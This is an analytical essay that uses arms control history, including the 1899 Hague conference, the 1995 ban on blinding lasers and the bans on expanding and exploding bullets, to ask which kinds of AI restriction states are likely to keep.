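# Which kinds of AI restrictions states keep: the evidence of arms control history

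## What does it mean to say that states keep a restriction?

Arms control means agreements, written or tacit, in which states limit the weapons they develop, hold or use. Hindu law texts condemned poisoned and barbed arrows about two thousand years ago, and since the 1860s states have practiced arms control mostly through treaties. People who want restrictions on artificial intelligence now look to that history for guidance. Their proposals range from a ban on weapons that choose their own targets to an international cap on the computing power that developers may use to train AI systems. A common reading of the history is that states keep bans on specific weapons but refuse limits on general capabilities, or accept them and then break them. On that view, states might keep a ban on a particular AI weapon but would almost certainly not keep a general cap on AI.

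### The Hague, 1899

The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 offers a small test, because the same delegates considered both sorts of proposal that summer. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had called the conference mainly to halt the growth of armaments, and twenty-six governments took part. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900), a first-hand account by a member of the American delegation, prints the Russian plan. Under it, no state would increase its peacetime troops or military budget for five years. For three years, each state would also keep its naval budget to a fixed total and publish in advance the tonnage of the warships it meant to build and the size of its crews. The troop limit excluded colonial troops and, the Russian delegate Colonel Gilinsky added, Russian troops in Central Asia and on the Amur.

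The military experts rejected the plan after two meetings. The German delegate, General von Schwarzhoff, had already given the main objection. He argued that military strength also depends on railways, fortresses, reserves, schooling and length of service, so a state could become much stronger without adding troops. Countries outside Europe could hardly limit their armies if the rule exempted nearby colonial troops, the only ones that threatened them. And Germany's own army law already provided for growth until 1902 or 1903. Every member of the sub-committee except Gilinsky advised against the plan. The conference instead adopted a resolution, recorded in the *Final Act of the International Peace Conference*, that restricting military spending was "extremely desirable", and expressed the wish that governments would look into the matter. The powers repeated the resolution eight years later,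 and the *Final Act of the Second Peace Conference* (1907) notes that military spending had meanwhile risen considerably in almost every country.

The delegates of 1899 adopted three narrow bans, on bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, on projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas, and on launching projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other similar new methods". The committee passed the bullet ban by twenty to two, with Britain and the United States against. Only the United States opposed the gas ban outright. The balloon ban passed unanimously after the American Captain Crozier had it shortened from a perpetual ban to a five-year one, which let states reconsider if inventors improved the balloon.

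Armies have largely kept the bullet ban, but the belligerents of the First World War broke the gas ban, and the balloon ban lapsed. The conference therefore supports the common view much better on general limits, which governments did refuse, than on specific bans, since only one of the three they accepted held.

They also rejected many specific proposals. An agreement not to adopt automatic muskets won nine votes, with six against and six abstentions, but went no further. A ban on mining shells for field artillery lost by eleven to ten. Most governments would have stopped building warships with rams if all the others had done so, but four would not. A freeze on new musket models failed over the question of what counted as a new model. Holls concluded from the musket vote that no great power except Russia would accept a restriction on improvements that made weapons more efficient. The distinction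 between useful and useless weapons competes with the one between specific and general restrictions as an explanation of nearly every later case.

### Published versions of the view

The nearest published versions of the common view make narrower claims. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed cases from ancient India to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions and found that complete bans on a weapon usually do better than rules that allow it in some circumstances and forbid it in others. They judge a ban on all military uses of AI "likely infeasible", partly because too many actors will have the technology and partly because "no AI" does not mark a clear line as "no gas" does. They say it would be like pledging in the late nineteenth century to fight wars without industry. They think states may still agree to limit particular military applications. But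 their main historical contrast is between banning a weapon and regulating its use, which differs somewhat from the contrast between a specific weapon and a general capability.

Crootof (2015) addresses narrowness more directly in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, a law review article on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The article identifies eight traits that successful bans tend to share, including a clear and narrowly drawn prohibition. Such a ban lets states know exactly what they are giving up and lets other states recognise a breach. Later the same year, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) merged that list with one from Watts (2015), *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. The resulting twelve conditions include scope, whether the weapon works and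 whether armies already have it. Watts's own six main criteria leave out scope and all concern the weapon and its effects. How much weight narrowness deserves is therefore an open question, even among people who have read the same history.

### Four kinds of restriction

"Specific" and "general" are loose words. It helps to sort restrictions into four kinds.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
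| Ban on a weapon | Forbids one defined kind of weapon in all circumstances | The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently |
| Rule on use | Allows a weapon but forbids it against some targets or in some conditions | The 1907 Hague rule against bombarding undefended towns |
| Limit on a capability | Caps or forbids a broad military or technical ability, whatever device provides it | The Russian freeze of 1899, which the conference turned down |
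| Control of an input | Restricts a material or machine that builders need | The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 1985 to stop exports of technology for making chemical and biological weapons |

The kinds of restriction can run into one another. The balloon ban, for example, began as a very specific ban on a weapon and became a limit on a capability once aeroplanes existed. The 1899 text also covered "other similar new methods", but this took nothing away from states, since nobody had a better way of dropping explosives from the air. When governments renewed the ban in 1907 with nearly the same phrase, the Wright brothers had flown, so the phrase now covered aeroplanes. Crootof suggests that the wider wording may have kept ratifications down, and also observes that states were far less willing to renounce bombing from the air once they had aeroplanes. The aeroplane looks like the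 better explanation, because the wording hardly changed between the two texts.

Drafters can also choose one kind of restriction as a stand-in for another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, restricts AI training by the number of computing operations used. Its drafters explain that operations are fairly easy to define and measure, but that they would have preferred to set the limits by what the trained system can do. The treaty therefore controls an input in order to limit a capability. Several Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile, including conventional ones, because a rule against nuclear warheads alone would have been harder to check.

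It can therefore be misleading to call a rule "specific" because its text names one object. It matters at least as much what a government had to give up when the rule became a burden, and that can change while the text stays the same.

### When a restriction counts as kept

States have kept a restriction, or the restriction has held, if they acted with restraint, in peace and in war, when they could have broken it. Scharre and Lamberth use a similar standard. They call arms control successful when it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use, and they add that few agreements have no violations at all. Crootof requires that states have both enacted and obeyed a ban. A restriction can therefore fail because it never becomes a treaty, as with the Russian freeze, or because states break it after accepting it, as with the gas ban.

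Signing a treaty is little proof that a state will keep to it. The Soviet Union was building up a biological weapons programme when it signed the 1972 treaty that outlawed such weapons. States also sometimes show restraint without signing anything, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from fielding the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation.

Ratification is somewhat better evidence, depending on who ratifies. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that democracies are more likely to comply with a treaty on the conduct of war if they have ratified it, but that ratification makes no difference to how non-democracies behave. When both sides in a war have ratified, each has a firmer basis for holding the other to the rule.

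Some agreements, such as caps on how many missiles a state may own, can be judged entirely by conduct in peacetime. Peacetime is an easy test for a rule about fighting, because nobody is yet losing a war. Several powers observed limits on submarines and bombing at the start of the world wars, then dropped them. Conduct in war therefore matters most for such rules, but we also need to check whether a state would have gained by breaking them.

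That last check is the hardest to carry out, but it matters a great deal because a state that gives up a useless weapon has shown nothing about its respect for rules. Crootof quotes M. W. Royse, who decided in 1928, looking back at the Hague bans, that diplomats restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control, similarly argues that restraint was easier with gas and germs because they are unreliable, hard to control and often worse than conventional arms. That rating is qualitative, and Scharre and Lamberth assess gas differently. They point out that the mere threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which slows soldiers down and spoils their aim, so far more states would be expected to have used it if only military value mattered.

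Nobody can rerun a war to settle such disputes, but useful clues come from what officers said about a weapon before the ban and what governments did with it where the ban did not apply. For example, police forces regularly use expanding bullets, so the armies that do without them are giving up something of practical value.

### Four ideas that recur

Reciprocity is restraint that lasts because each side expects the other to answer a breach in kind. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a bayonet with a saw-toothed back edge, which no treaty covered, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners caught with one. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* treats reciprocity more broadly, as a set of mutual expectations that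 includes soldiers' own sense of what is fair.

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a line so simple that rivals can settle on it with little or no negotiation. The standard example is "no gas", since a soldier can tell at once whether the enemy has crossed that line. Rivals would keep arguing over a limit such as "only a little gas, and only near the front".

Verification is how one state checks that another is obeying a restriction. In 1899 Auguste Beernaert, the Belgian chairman of the arms committee, asked how anyone would fix and verify the troop numbers in the Russian plan. Some treaties provide for inspectors, while others leave states to check for themselves. The 1922 Washington treaty on warships left it to states, perhaps because a battleship under construction is hard to hide. Software is much easier to hide, and a missile that finds its own target can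 look exactly like one that does not.

Substitution means obeying the letter of a rule by switching to something similar that the rule does not cover. Schwarzhoff opposed the Russian freeze largely on these grounds, arguing that if the number of soldiers were capped, governments would spend on railways and reserves instead. Captain Crozier made the same complaint against the narrowest rule under discussion, the bullet ban, which described how a forbidden bullet was built. He warned that an engineer could design a bullet that did not expand but tumbled end over end in the body, which would be both legal and crueller. Substitution is a danger for both broad and narrow rules, but rules differ in how good the nearest substitute is and whether it brings back the harm that the drafters feared.

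### What the record should look like if the view is right

If the common view is right, states should mostly have kept bans on a weapon, in war as well as in peace, and mostly have refused or broken limits on a capability. Where a ban on a weapon did collapse, it should often have come to cover a much broader ability, as the balloon ban did. The common view makes no clear prediction about rules on use, which name a specific weapon but let armies keep it. Scharre and Lamberth's version predicts that these rules will fail once the fighting gets serious.

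Scope also has to affect whether states keep a ban when the weapons compared have similar military value. If the narrow bans that held all covered weapons that armies had little use for, then usefulness explains the pattern and narrowness does not. The most informative cases are narrow bans on weapons that armies wanted and broad limits on things that states could easily do without.

Existing tallies leave the matter unsettled. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, reports that states have generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, that limits on attacking civilians have generally failed, and that the rules on prisoners of war have worked in some cases and not in others. The first two findings fit Scharre and Lamberth's version well. But Scharre and Lamberth's case table lists the 1899 ban on gas shells as a failure and the caps on American and Soviet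 nuclear launchers as successes. Those caps look more like limits on a capability than bans on a weapon. The common view is a claim about odds, so a few such exceptions would not refute it. It would be seriously weakened if the exceptions shared a feature, such as needing the consent of only two governments, that predicts the outcome better than scope does.

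## Has the ban on blinding lasers held, and why?

States have kept the ban on blinding lasers so far, but they have probably given up little by doing so. They adopted it in October 1995 as Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols each deal with one kind of weapon and whose members decide by consensus. The ban looks like the best case for the common view because it covers one narrow kind of weapon, and Scharre and Lamberth judged in 2022 that it had worked "remarkably well to date". Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite it as a model.

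### What the protocol forbids

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", whether blinding is their "sole combat function" or one of several. States may not use such weapons or transfer them to anyone, but they may still develop, build and store them. Doswald-Beck (1996), who followed the talks as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that ten states wanted to forbid production too. Four states objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Doswald-Beck also explains how the negotiators arrived at each phrase of the protocol.

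The negotiators disagreed about what "specifically designed" meant. The French took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", the British preferred "primarily", and the Americans said the phrase already covered a laser that had blinding as just one of its functions. The ICRC persuaded the negotiators to write the American reading into the text. The test is therefore what the designers intended the laser to do, which may be much less than what it can do. The words "combat function" tie the test to the weapon's intended use in battle. A rangefinder is meant to measure distance, so it stays lawful even though its beam can destroy a retina.

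The ban defines "permanent blindness" as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200 on the standard eye chart. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a normal eye sees at 200. Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, told delegates that the chart was the wrong measure, because it tests for blur and a laser destroys patches of the retina. Several delegations still insisted on a number so that they could establish a breach, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. Because the test uses both eyes together, a soldier who lost sight in only one eye would not count as blind on a literal reading.

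"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. It leaves out people looking through binoculars or a gunsight, which is the largest gap in the text. A laser beam passes through binoculars without damaging them, and the lenses concentrate it on the eye. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could fairly call such blinding incidental. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published just before the final talks, called the phrase "particularly telling and objectionable".

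The definitions leave four common kinds of military laser lawful.

| Laser | What it does | Why it stays lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Dazzler | Blinds a person briefly with glare | The blindness passes |
| Rangefinder or target designator | Measures distance or marks a target for other weapons | Blinding is not its combat function |
| Anti-sensor laser | Jams or burns out cameras, night sights and other optics | Its target is equipment, and Article 3 exempts incidental blinding |
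| High-energy laser | Burns through drones, boats or missiles | Any blinding is a side effect |

Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding anyone with these other lasers, for example by training their troops. Doswald-Beck reads this to mean that a commander may not order soldiers to blind people with a rangefinder. Britain and the United States had resisted a flat rule against blinding people this way, because they feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges.

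### How the ban came about

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973 (Arkin 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). When it tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. But Britain had already put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on warships. Doswald-Beck describes it as the only blinding laser that any state had deployed.

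The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Laser specialists, eye doctors and psychiatrists reviewed the medical evidence, partly to answer officials who argued that a soldier is better off blind than dead. The US Army's top lawyer, Major General Hugh Overholt, had made a similar argument in a memorandum that the ICRC reproduces as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). He concluded that armies could lawfully use lasers to blind enemy soldiers on purpose. He reasoned that shells, mines and bullets also blind people, and often kill them, so lasers did not cause "unnecessary suffering", the legal test for a cruel weapon. He added that a gunner who aimed a laser at a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, so it made little sense to protect a soldier walking ten metres away.

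In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW. Most governments wanted the conference to tighten the rules on land mines, and Sweden had to press hard to leave room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers. Only the United States opposed the idea outright, but one state could block it if the conference required consensus.

Doswald-Beck thinks two weapons that were close to the market that year helped the campaign, because they alarmed ministries that had regarded the problem as remote. At an arms fair in the Philippines, the Chinese company Norinco advertised the ZM-87, a 73-pound laser on a tripod, as a way "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Human Rights Watch reported that the weapon's specifications gave a range of two to three kilometres for eye injury and ten for temporary blinding. The US Army was preparing to buy about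 2,500 Laser Countermeasure Systems (LCMS), rifle attachments that could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet, at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

In May 1995, Human Rights Watch described ten American laser programmes, and in July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to renounce deliberate blinding. On 31 August, the Army awarded a contract for fifty LCMS prototypes. The next day, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support a treaty.

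His wording became the core of Article 1, so the ban's strongest opponent largely decided what it covered. Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had phrased the policy to save all its existing programmes, including the LCMS, but the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS in October. China, which had said little about lasers before the conference, joined the consensus, and Norinco seems to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale. The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. The United States did not formally join until 2009, so for more than a decade it followed the ban only as a matter of policy.

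### The record since 1995

Since 1995, no state has been publicly confirmed to have used a laser built to blind people. There may have been earlier cases. American military medical analysts quoted by Human Rights Watch thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier lost the vision in one eye after seeing a red flash from an Iraqi bunker.

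Such injuries are hard to interpret because ordinary equipment can cause them. A 19-year-old German civilian suffered damage to both eyes while watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away. A doctor can recognise a laser burn but cannot tell from it what the designer or the gunner intended. The protocol also does not provide for inspectors. Austria proposed that members should at least consult each other about compliance, but the negotiators ran out of time to consider the proposal.

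The disputed cases mostly concern dazzlers. Just before the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch complained in *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998) that the Pentagon seemed to be modifying some of its old blinding lasers and relabelling them as dazzlers. It feared "blinding laser weapons in disguise". The complaint has some force because, as Doswald-Beck notes, any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. Whether a dazzler stays within the spirit of the ban therefore depends on its power, its range and how carefully it is used.

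China provided a more striking case in December 2015. CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a digest from an Indian research centre, quotes the army newspaper PLA Daily as reporting that China had been updating its "home-made blinding laser weapons", whose main purpose was to blind targets at short range. An American laser-safety website concluded in *China: Military is equipped with blinding laser weapons* that using them appeared to violate the protocol. That may be true of use, but the protocol does not ban owning them, whatever their designers intended. Rick Fisher, an expert on Chinese arms, told the Washington Free Beacon that the weapons were dazzlers and that China might be offering them for export. If they are built to blind permanently, exporting them would clearly breach the protocol.

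States also use lasers to harass each other in peacetime. The Pentagon complained in 2018 that Chinese personnel in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. Australia in 2022 and Germany in 2025 accused Chinese warships of pointing lasers at their patrol aircraft. China rejected the accusations. Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023) reported a complaint that a laser had temporarily blinded a ship's crew. Pilots also face lasers from non-state sources, and *Air Force to issue protective eyewear as laser pointer incidents surge* (Cohen 2023) reported that the US Air Force was issuing protective gear to aircrews. None of these incidents is a proven breach, since the protocol does not forbid brief dazzling. They do show substitution, because states have given up one kind of laser attack on the eyes and kept a milder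 one.

High-energy lasers may strain the ban more. Some militaries now deploy them against drones (Chapple, *Magic Bullet?*). In late August 2026, the American military used a laser to shoot down three drug-cartel drones in southern Texas (Stone 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). In September, the US Navy's top officer ordered the service to get high-energy lasers to sailors as soon as possible (Ceder 2026, *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*).

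These weapons comply with Article 1 because they are designed to burn machines. But beams of this power can damage eyes even after reflecting off a surface, and operators make mistakes. *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that the military mistakenly brought down a US border agency drone. A similar mistake with a crewed aircraft could blind the pilot even if the beam did little damage to the aircraft.

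The larger strain on the ban comes from a change in what states must do to comply. In 1995 a state could comply by not buying a particular kind of weapon. Once its ships and vehicles carry lasers that can blind people from far away, it must stop its crews from aiming them at eyes. For these lasers, the ban on a weapon becomes a rule on use, a kind of rule that Scharre and Lamberth find more likely to fail. The balloon ban of 1899 changed in a similar way.

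### Narrowness, low value or cruelty?

The ban's narrow wording explains why states could agree to it. The ICRC had proposed a simple rule against blinding as a method of warfare, and Sweden had proposed one against using laser beams to damage eyesight. Most delegations would have accepted such a rule, but Britain, France and the United States would not accept one that might restrict their rangefinders and anti-sensor lasers. Watts also credits the agreement partly to language that protected other uses of lasers.

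The ban's narrowness explains much less about why states then kept it. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS even though a 1994 Army legal memorandum had concluded that even a ban on weapons intended solely to blind people would not cover it, because its main target was optics. Doswald-Beck observed in 1996 that states were following the protocol's general aim rather than its exact wording.

Scharre and Lamberth make a related argument, that the ban works because it is a clear focal point. "No blinding lasers" is easy to remember, but it is less clear in the field than "no gas", because a soldier who sees a flash cannot tell whether it came from a dazzler, a rangefinder or a forbidden weapon.

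The case that blinding lasers had little value is stronger. Human Rights Watch cites some estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding one. A gunner could not easily see whether the beam had hit or how far it had missed. Watts adds that a laser needs a direct line of sight and cannot reach any target that other weapons can't. Blinding someone permanently also adds little if a laser can already dazzle them, since losing sight for a minute may disable a driver or sniper for as long as necessary.

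This evidence comes largely from interested parties. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, and the Pentagon officials who played down the weapon were defending a decision they had just made. The Marine Corps did want lasers of this type, ranking an anti-optics laser fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat. But neither that ranking nor the Army's order for the LCMS shows much demand for permanent blinding itself.

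Revulsion at blinding clearly mattered too. The cover of the ICRC's brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and the World Medical Association and groups of blinded veterans joined the campaign. Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the American force covering the UN withdrawal from Somalia in 1995, forbade his troops to use lasers even to dazzle people, according to Arkin. Army lawyers had already approved that use.

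But revulsion did not determine the protocol's terms, because states refused to ban blinding in general. It remains lawful to blind a soldier with a shell fragment. *Don't hinder development of laser countermeasures*, a letter to the editor in Military & Aerospace Electronics written after the protocol's adoption, insisted that the 1988 legal opinion was still the American position.

The Pentagon also had a selfish motive. American forces relied heavily on optics and had reason to fear a cheap weapon that attacked both the optics and their users. When the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, its spokesman said it hoped to "stop a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, gave two other reasons: many people were uncomfortable with blinding, and there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for the weapon. His account is probably close to the truth.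 Disgust put the issue on the agenda and made the weapon embarrassing, but the Pentagon could give in because it had little to lose.

Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations. Internal records would show real restraint if officers had asked for a blinding laser they thought useful and lawyers had refused because of the protocol. Comparing members with states outside the protocol would also help. In 2015 Watts counted 104 parties and listed Egypt, Iran, North Korea, South Korea and Syria among the states that had not joined. Afghanistan, also on that list, joined in 2017, according to the legal database vLex. If outsiders also do without blinding lasers, the treaty is probably not what restrains the members, but it matters if outsiders adopt them and members do not. The best evidence would be a war in which members still abstained after a change in the technology had made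 permanent blinding much more useful than dazzling.

Until then the clean record is weak evidence, because we would expect it with or without the ban. Suppose that without a ban, 95 per cent of wars would pass without blinding lasers because nobody wants them, and that a ban raises this to 99 per cent. A war without them is then almost no evidence that the ban works. If armies would otherwise use a weapon in nine wars out of ten, a single war without it would be strong evidence that a ban worked. Even a war as large as the one in Ukraine is a poor test of Protocol IV, because small drones and artillery can kill the observers and gunners whom a laser would only blind.

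## How far have armies kept the ban on expanding bullets?

Armies have largely kept the ban on expanding bullets in wars between states. We can learn more from this case than from blinding lasers, because British troops had already used expanding bullets in battle and their government wanted to keep them. But armies have also adopted lawful bullets that can cause similar wounds, so it is less clear how much suffering the ban has prevented. By contrast, states routinely field ammunition that the text of an older ban, on exploding bullets, forbids, but they mostly respect that ban's purpose.

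### Exploding bullets

In 1863 Russian engineers built a small bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, so that soldiers could blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had modified it to explode in soft material, including the human body. Tsar Alexander II then called a conference that adopted the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Nineteen states joined it and renounced, in wars among themselves, any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or carried an inflammable charge. According to the preamble, as published by the ICRC, an army needs only to disable as many men as possible, so weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go beyond that need. Watts cites speculation that Russia also feared an arms race in exploding ammunition that it could not afford.

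The declaration's wording covers much ammunition that armies now regard as ordinary. By the early 1920s, draft rules for air warfare allowed aircrews and anti-aircraft gunners to fire explosive bullets. Several armies later deployed exploding 12.7 mm rounds, which weigh far less than 400 grams, against lightly armoured vehicles. They argue that the declaration does not apply because the rounds are meant to destroy equipment. Standard-issue tracer bullets also carry an inflammable charge, which burns in flight so that the gunner can see where the fire is going.

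The remaining rule on exploding bullets is closer to a limit on use than a ban on the weapon. Watts thinks customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty, probably forbids only rounds designed or used to explode on contact with human tissue. On that reading, a gunner may fire an exploding round at a truck but not at a soldier standing beside it. The United States rejects even the ICRC's view that all use of such rounds against people is unlawful, and governments left exploding bullets off the International Criminal Court's list of war crimes.

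Armies have sometimes broken this narrower rule too. *Expanding Bullets* (Cornish, 2015) describes an Austro-Hungarian bullet of the First World War that made a small flash on impact to help soldiers find the range. A published inquiry into atrocities in Serbia included photographic evidence that troops had fired it at people, though it is uncertain how common or official the practice was. In the Second World War, the German High Command authorised snipers on the Eastern Front to use a similar round against soldiers. These cases look like exceptions, perhaps because an exploding bullet gives a rifleman little advantage over an ordinary one.

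### The Dum Dum bullet and the 1899 declaration

Britain wanted expanding bullets much more than anyone has wanted exploding ones. Around 1890 its army adopted a rifle that fired a narrow .303-inch bullet in a hard metal jacket. The bullet flew further and straighter than the old lead ones, but troops in India and Africa complained that it passed through enemies without stopping them. Andrew reports in *Over a century of service* that during one campaign in India the British secretly executed captured mullahs with both the old rifle and the new one, to compare the wounds.

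The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, solved the problem by removing about a millimetre of jacket from the bullet's nose, which exposed a circle of soft lead four millimetres across. British factories followed with hollow-nosed versions. Finabel (2026), a European centre for cooperation between armies, notes that this was partly a return to earlier practice, since bullets before the mid-nineteenth century were soft lead and also expanded. British delegates argued at The Hague in 1899 that the new bullets wounded less severely than those of earlier rifles.

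The Swiss delegation raised the subject at the conference. Supporters of a ban relied on experiments by Professor von Bruns of Tübingen, but he had tested modified German military bullets and hunting ammunition, not the British round. British delegates replied that their troops needed expanding bullets in colonial wars, against fighters who kept charging after being hit by ordinary bullets. Captain Crozier, the United States delegate, wanted a rule against bullets that "inflict unnecessarily cruel wounds", whatever their construction.

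The conference chose to regulate how bullets were built. It adopted the *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* by twenty-two votes to two, with Portugal abstaining. The declaration forbids bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose hard jacket has cuts in it or leaves part of the core bare. It applies only in wars between its parties, and stops applying if a non-party joins the fighting.

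Most governments gave up little by voting for the ban. *Against the laws of humanity*, a history of the ban, notes that few armies other than Britain's used expanding bullets. The Dutch also had a quarrel with Britain over its treatment of the Boers, the Dutch-descended settlers in South Africa. The real test of the ban was whether Britain would give up a weapon that it alone relied on.

### What an expanding bullet does

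A bullet injures by transferring energy to the body. A pointed or rounded bullet that keeps its shape may pass straight through and keep most of its energy. An expanding bullet flattens into a mushroom shape, slows sharply and pushes the surrounding flesh violently aside. Figures in Longuet (2016), *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, allow a rough comparison at very close range, if we assume that both versions of the rifle bullet left the barrel with equal energy.

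| Bullet | Energy on leaving the barrel | Share left in the body | Energy left in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| .303 rifle bullet, full jacket | About 3,100 joules | About 20% | About 600 joules |
| .303 rifle bullet, Dum Dum type | About 3,100 joules | About 80% | About 2,500 joules |
| 9 mm police pistol bullet, expanding | 490 joules | At most 100% | At most 490 joules |

Longuet cites a study of war surgery in which fewer than 20 per cent of patients died from abdominal wounds that had absorbed less than 1,100 joules, while about 80 per cent died at 1,500 joules.

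According to Scharre and Lamberth, police forces prefer expanding bullets because they are better at stopping an attacker and less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. This is some evidence against the view that states give up only useless weapons, but the table shows that the comparison between police and armies has limits. Police mostly fire pistols, and even an expanding pistol bullet may leave less energy in the body than a fully jacketed rifle bullet. Longuet therefore argues that police ammunition breaks the letter of the 1899 rule but respects its spirit. A soldier's rifle bullet starts with several times as much energy as a pistol bullet, and it often has to go through doors, vehicles or other cover, which bullets that flatten easily penetrate poorly.

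Hays Parks, who represented the United States in later talks on bullets, argues in Small Arms Defense Journal that armies complied mainly for practical reasons. Jacketed bullets feed more reliably, especially in machine guns, armies saw no need for anything else, and each wanted to supply as few kinds of ammunition as possible. These reasons probably explain much of the good record, but not all of it, because the British army did see a need for expanding bullets in the 1890s and American soldiers saw one again in Iraq and Afghanistan. Just Security's *The DOD Law of War Manual Returns Hollow Point Bullets* (2015), by a military lawyer who had long opposed the ban, reports soldiers' complaints that in towns their standard rifle round went "through and through" people, so the enemy kept fighting, and the extra shots and ricochets endangered civilians.

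### The record in war

Britain's behaviour just after the conference is the best evidence that the ban restrained anyone. In July 1899, the month the other governments adopted it, the British government ordered that troops mobilising for South Africa receive only jacketed bullets. When the Boer War began in October, it told them to send all hollow-nosed ammunition home. Britain had refused to join the declaration and did so only in 1907, so no treaty required either order. Cartridges found on the battlefields suggest that some British soldiers fired expanding bullets anyway, and that the Boers did too.

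But Britain reissued hollow-nosed bullets for a campaign in Somaliland, so the army still thought them useful, though it had withheld them in the war against the Boers. Racism explains much of the difference in treatment, since many Europeans thought the laws of war did not protect people they considered uncivilised. Reciprocity probably mattered too, because the Boers had modern rifles and could have fired expanding bullets back. The bullets' jackets also sometimes stuck in the barrel, which must have made them easier to give up, but Britain still used them in Somaliland.

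In the First World War, both sides accused each other of using illegal bullets. Germany complained officially about a British revolver cartridge with a flat nose of bare lead, and Britain hastily withdrew it from the front. According to Cornish, Britain kept other revolver rounds of unjacketed lead that were also likely to expand. Turkish, Russian and Italian troops, and German troops in Africa, fired plain lead bullets from old rifles, and governments accepted that the declaration did not outlaw these bullets. Some soldiers filed down the tips of their bullets, but this made them inaccurate and could damage the rifle.

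Since then the record has been good. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, knew of allegations but no proven violation. The lack of inspectors weakens this finding, but large-scale use would leave many cartridges behind. Armies also use jacketed ammunition in many wars that the declaration does not cover, such as civil wars and wars involving states outside it. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* lists only 59 parties. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Russia and Ukraine as parties.

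### The American dissent

The United States has never joined the declaration. For most of the twentieth century this made little practical difference, because the US government said it would apply the declaration's terms in wars between states, and Army lawyers learned in training that hollow-point bullets were unlawful in combat. American forces made exceptions for counterterrorism and hostage rescue, where a bullet that passes through its target could kill a hostage.

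The Pentagon changed its stated position in 2015, when its new *Law of War Manual* said that the law of war "does not prohibit" expanding bullets. In its view, they are unlawful only if designed to cause superfluous injury, which is close to what Crozier had proposed in 1899. The manual gives three reasons: the declaration binds only its parties, a 2013 Pentagon review concluded that the declaration does not reflect customary law, and modern expanding bullets are not inherently cruel. It cites their widespread use by police as evidence for the third.

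The ICRC disagrees. Its 2005 study of customary law found that the ban applies to every state, in civil wars as well as international ones, and treated American practice as a possible and ambiguous exception. Most governments side with the ICRC in their military manuals. The statute of the International Criminal Court also makes using expanding bullets a war crime, in wording that the Case Matrix Network, a legal database, describes as identical to that of the 1899 declaration. In 2010 the court's members extended the crime to civil wars. To convict, however, prosecutors must show that the accused knew the bullets would "uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect". The Pentagon reads this requirement as support for its own position, because it makes the cruelty of the bullet part of the offence.

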